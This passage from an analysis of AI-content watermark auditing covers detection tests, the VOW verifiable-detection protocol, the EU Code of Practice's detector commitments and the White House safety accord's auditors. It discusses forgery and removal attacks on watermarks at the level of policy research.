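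Nemecek, Jiang and Ayday ran a very small test of this kind, using five outputs each of text, audio, images and video, plus two edited copies of each output. For text and audio, the detectors found 9 of the 10 originals but only 1 of the 20 edited copies. For images and video, they found all 10 originals and 19 of the 20 edited copies. The text test used the open-source SynthID-Text, and the other three used watermarks from Meta.

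With five files per medium, the results are rough, and none of the tests ran on a company's live product. Even so, the gap between the media is too large to put down to chance. An auditor who finds that a company's images survive handling should not assume that its speech does too.

Deliberate removal needs a separate test with a stated attacker.

### What remains in the company's hands

The blinded test measures how often the detector is right, but not how it reaches its answers. A company could keep a record of everything it generates, compare each upload with those records and answer "watermark found" without embedding a watermark. From the outside, such a service could look exactly like a good detector. *Secure and Robust Watermarking for AI-generated Images* (2025), a survey, calls this dependence on the company a trust asymmetry.

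Companies have a reason to keep their detectors private, because in most schemes anyone who could check for the watermark independently could also forge it. *DHMark* (2026), which proposes a text watermark, therefore distinguishes public detection, where anyone can run the test, from public verifiability, where anyone can run the test but only the issuer can create a mark that passes.

Signed metadata is already publicly verifiable in this sense. Four approaches could bring watermarks closer to it.

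The company can publish a specification containing everything needed to build a detector. This is safe only if the watermark uses separate keys for writing and reading, and existing designs of that kind have serious drawbacks. Luan and colleagues tested one that hides a cryptographic signature in the text. It needed about 1,000 tokens, and at that length the detector found 97.4% of the marked texts. But with the watermark, the small model they used answered only 1% of school maths problems correctly, down from 81%.

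For images, *PP-Mark* (2026) pairs a watermark with a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a calculation gave the stated result without revealing the secret number used in it. Anyone can then verify the mark from public material. In this design, only sampling can expose a company that leaves the mark out.

If the company releases a detector that runs on the tester's own computer, the tester can run it on millions of photographs, and the company cannot change the program or look up its records during a test. For text, Luan and colleagues tested a scheme that releases a trained neural network as its detector. It wrongly flagged 1,748 of a million unmarked texts (about 0.17%), more than 100 times as many as their own detector, although the released network has no setting that fixes its false-positive rate in advance.

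The company deposits its key and detector with a third party, either a regulator or a test laboratory. Nemecek, Jiang and Ayday cite two precedents for using a laboratory. Accredited private laboratories test cryptographic products in the United States before a federal agency validates them, and a similar arrangement exists for medical devices.

A laboratory with the keys could also answer questions that no outside experiment can. A company that used a different key for each customer could trace a text to a customer by checking which key matched, and outsiders could not detect this. Nemecek and colleagues conclude that only an independent audit of how Anthropic manages its keys could confirm its assurance that its watermark does not identify users.

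The laboratory would have to buy files anonymously and run the detector on them to check that the deposited key is the one in use. The public would still have to trust the laboratory, and a leak of the key could let people forge the mark on anything.

In verifiable detection, the company keeps the key and runs the service, but every answer comes with a mathematical proof that the company used the right key.

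### How VOW checks the detector's answer

Luan and colleagues' protocol, VOW, builds on the green-list watermark to make detection verifiable for text. They designed it for organisations that want to check their own documents without showing them to the AI company, but an outside auditor could also use it.

1. Before using the watermark, the company publishes a signed setup record. This contains a public key that matches the secret one, the exact statistical test and its threshold, and a list of the outputs that the company says it will mark.
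2. The auditor splits the text into tokens and lists every distinct group of three in a row. The secret key determines whether the third token in each group counts as green after the first two.
3. The auditor turns each group x into a mathematical object H(x) and raises it to a random secret power r. The company receives H(x)ʳ, which looks like noise.
4. The company raises this to the power of its secret key k and returns H(x)ʳᵏ. It adds one proof for the whole batch that k is the key to which the setup record commits it.
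5. The auditor checks the proof and rejects the answer if it fails. Otherwise the auditor undoes r to get H(x)ᵏ, and a further hash turns this into a number between 0 and 1. The token is green if the number is below 0.5.
6. The auditor counts the green tokens and runs the published test. At a false-positive rate of one in 100,000, a text with 200 distinct groups needs at least 131 green ones.
7. The auditor keeps the whole exchange, including the random powers. Anyone who has the text, this record and the setup record can repeat the calculation later without contacting the company.

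The developer never learns what the text is, and it cannot make a wrong answer pass the check. It can still refuse to answer, including by refusing a particular account, but it cannot single out texts whose results would be awkward for it, because it cannot see them. The computation takes about 62 milliseconds for a 500-token text, and the messages are about 13.5 times the size of the text.

The published list of outputs helps with the first part of the audit because it commits the company to a definition of "all our products" before anyone tests them. The auditor still has to sample those outputs to check whether the company keeps to the list.

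VOW misses about 0.6% of marked 200-token texts, so a product that marks everything can still fail some tests. If the auditor tested 59 texts, such a product would pass all of them only about 70% of the time. Testing 93 texts and allowing one miss supports the same 95% lower bound, and the same product would then pass about 89% of the time.

VOW does not make the watermark stronger. After another language model paraphrased the marked texts, VOW detected fewer than one in ten of them, even at the looser false-positive rate of 1%. It also works only for green-list watermarks, so it does not cover the marks in Gemini and Claude. No AI company is known to offer it.

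| Who runs the detector | What outsiders still take on trust | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| The company, on its own servers | The answer itself | The company can change or withdraw the service |
| Anyone, from a public specification | Nothing about the answer | Forgery, unless the scheme has separate keys for writing and reading |
| Anyone, with released software | That the software reads the mark the products really use | Attackers can practise on it without limit |
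| A regulator or laboratory with the keys | The laboratory | A leak would allow forgery |
| The company, with a proof (VOW) | That the company will answer | Attackers can use the answers to build text that passes |

### What openness gives to attackers

Every approach that helps auditors also helps attackers. Luan and colleagues demonstrated this on their own protocol, VOW. Their attacker wrote text with an ordinary language model and asked the detection service, one word at a time, whether the next word was green. If it was not, the attacker tried the model's second choice. The attack averaged 1.5 questions per word, and all 1,000 forged texts passed as watermarked. They read only slightly less fluently than genuinely watermarked text. The same attack worked on two older green-list schemes. VOW's privacy also makes the attack harder to stop, because the company cannot see that someone is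 asking about near-identical texts.

The company could still notice the attack, because an honest auditor sends one batch per text, while this attacker sends hundreds of tiny requests in sequence. A minimum batch size or a limit on the number of requests would probably make this kind of forgery much slower without hindering auditors.

Forgery is a better reason for secrecy than removal, since several of the strongest removal attacks on images never consulted a detector.

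Nemecek and colleagues want detectors to return a confidence score rather than a yes-or-no answer, because a score shows how close an edited text came to the threshold. But attackers have used such scores to remove and forge text watermarks. A reasonable compromise would be to give the public yes-or-no answers with a limit on requests, and identified researchers scores without a limit.

### What the EU Code gives an auditor

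The Code comes close to that compromise on access. Signatories must provide a free detector that covers every kind of mark they use. Journalists, fact-checkers, independent researchers, civil society groups and regulators get unlimited free requests. Smaller companies may charge other heavy users a reasonable fee. For text watermarks, a company may restrict the detector to verified experts because the results are less reliable.

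Users can also download each result as a digitally signed file containing at least a hash of the content, an identifier for the detector and the time. With such files, The Intercept would have had a record of Gemini's three conflicting answers that Google could not dispute. The file need not state the detector's version, so a later auditor may not know whether the software has changed. Unlike VOW's proof, the signature shows only that the company gave the answer, not that the answer is correct.

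Results of a provenance check should indicate whether they rest on metadata, a watermark or something else, where technically feasible. Companies must delete uploaded content immediately after the check, so auditors cannot rely on the company's logs and have to keep their own files.

A company may release its detector as a public specification, as software or as an online service. The Code treats these options as equally good, although an online service leaves the auditor dependent on the company. If a company stops providing its own detector without replacing it, the company must hand the detector over to the authorities, which is a limited form of key escrow.

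Commitment 3 covers quality. Signatories have to measure their detectors' errors on their own marked content and on other content, as far as possible with data they did not use to develop the system. They also have to test the ordinary processing listed above and attacks such as removal and copying. The wording leaves them a good deal of room:

- There are no numbers. Reliability must reach "a high level" as far as is technically feasible.
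- The requirements apply to all of a company's marks taken together, so a weak watermark might pass if the metadata does well on another requirement.
- The company decides which attacks are plausible enough to test.
- The glossary defines the error rate as the probability of misclassifying content as AI-generated. Read literally, that covers false alarms and leaves out missed marks. Since the Code also calls for accuracy in finding the marks, a regulator would probably ask for both.

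By 2 February 2027, signatories must also make their watermark detectors work together. They can use a common interface that passes a file to the right detector, a publicly readable signpost in the content that names the detector to use, a shared detector, or something comparable. A journalist checking a picture of unknown origin should then have to try fewer websites.

Under Commitment 4 of the Code, companies largely do their own testing. They must test before launch and regularly afterwards, but until recognised methods exist they report "according to internal benchmarks and industry best practices". Bringing in independent experts is optional. A company that builds on another's model may rely on that company's test results. The authorities can request the documentation and access to the marking and detection systems, but the Code does not require companies to publish their error rates.

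Commitment 4 gives outsiders some leverage because it requires signatories to monitor "substantiated compliance shortcomings" that relevant third parties report, and to take appropriate corrective action. An archive of unmarked files with hashes, times and a repeatable procedure can substantiate a report well.

Signing may also reduce official scrutiny. According to the European Commission's *Signing the Code of Practice on transparency of AI-generated content* (2026), companies that have not signed may receive more requests for information. Signatories can rely on the Code to prove compliance only if the Commission judges it adequate after consulting the member states' AI Board.

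### WITNESS's objections and the case for flexibility

WITNESS (2026), which took part in drafting the Code, welcomes the two layers of marking and the free detectors that respect users' privacy. Its main objection is that signatories only have to state that AI made or altered the content, while details of the system, company, time and edits are optional.

An auditor who finds a badly marked file in circulation cannot tell from a bare flag which of a company's products or models made it. The signature may identify the company, but a watermark that carries only the flag does not, unless each company has its own key.

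WITNESS also objects that the Code only encourages developers of open-weight models to build in marking, although people often use such models to make the most harmful content. Auditing a company's own products cannot solve this problem. Third, WITNESS objects that the Code lacks strong requirements for public reporting and independent oversight by civil society. Santos and Castellanos, who work for WITNESS, add that market surveillance authorities will struggle to audit some exemptions, such as those for minor alterations and for real-time content that is technically impossible to label.

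The Code's drafters had reasons for keeping its requirements flexible. Marking techniques are changing quickly, so the Code accepts alternatives that work equally well. A fixed threshold could be too easy to meet for images and impossible for short text. The Code also allows simpler procedures for small companies, and the Commission has promised to review the Code at least every two years.

Nemecek, Jiang and Ayday, who are otherwise critical, accept that laws normally leave numerical limits to later standards. The US Clean Air Act, for example, directs the Environmental Protection Agency to set pollution limits. They object that nobody has yet written an equivalent standard for watermarks, so regulators cannot say how robust a watermark must be. They propose combining existing research benchmarks, such as WAVES for images and AudioMarkBench for audio, into a shared library for regulators,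 companies and auditors.

The argument for flexibility justifies letting companies choose their methods, but it is a weak reason to let them withhold results. A company can choose its own watermark and still publish its detection and false-positive rates for each edit on the Code's list. Outsiders could then repeat the measurements using the free access the Code already gives them, and a large gap between their results and the company's would be informative even without an official threshold.

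### Will the White House's auditors check provenance?

On 3 December 2026, the White House published deadlines for six companies that had signed a voluntary safety accord in September: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. Each is to hire an external auditor by 31 December, but the auditors have no deadline for finishing, as Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

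These auditors will probably not look at provenance. Under the accord, as quoted in Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), they are to assess whether a company's "controls, monitoring, and detection" work as intended. Detection here means the company's monitoring of its models. The controls concern what the models can do and whether they behave as intended, and the named risks are cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and unintended access to computer systems. Neither this account nor Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026) mentions watermarks, metadata or the marking of content. The 2023 White House commitments included watermarking but had no auditors.

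A company could still add marking to its auditor's brief, and the accord provides for regular meetings at which the companies update their standards. Unlike outsiders, an auditor with access to internal systems could get a complete list of the routes and read the code that applies the mark on each. Because the company would choose and pay that auditor, outsiders would still want to buy a few files from every route on the list and check them.
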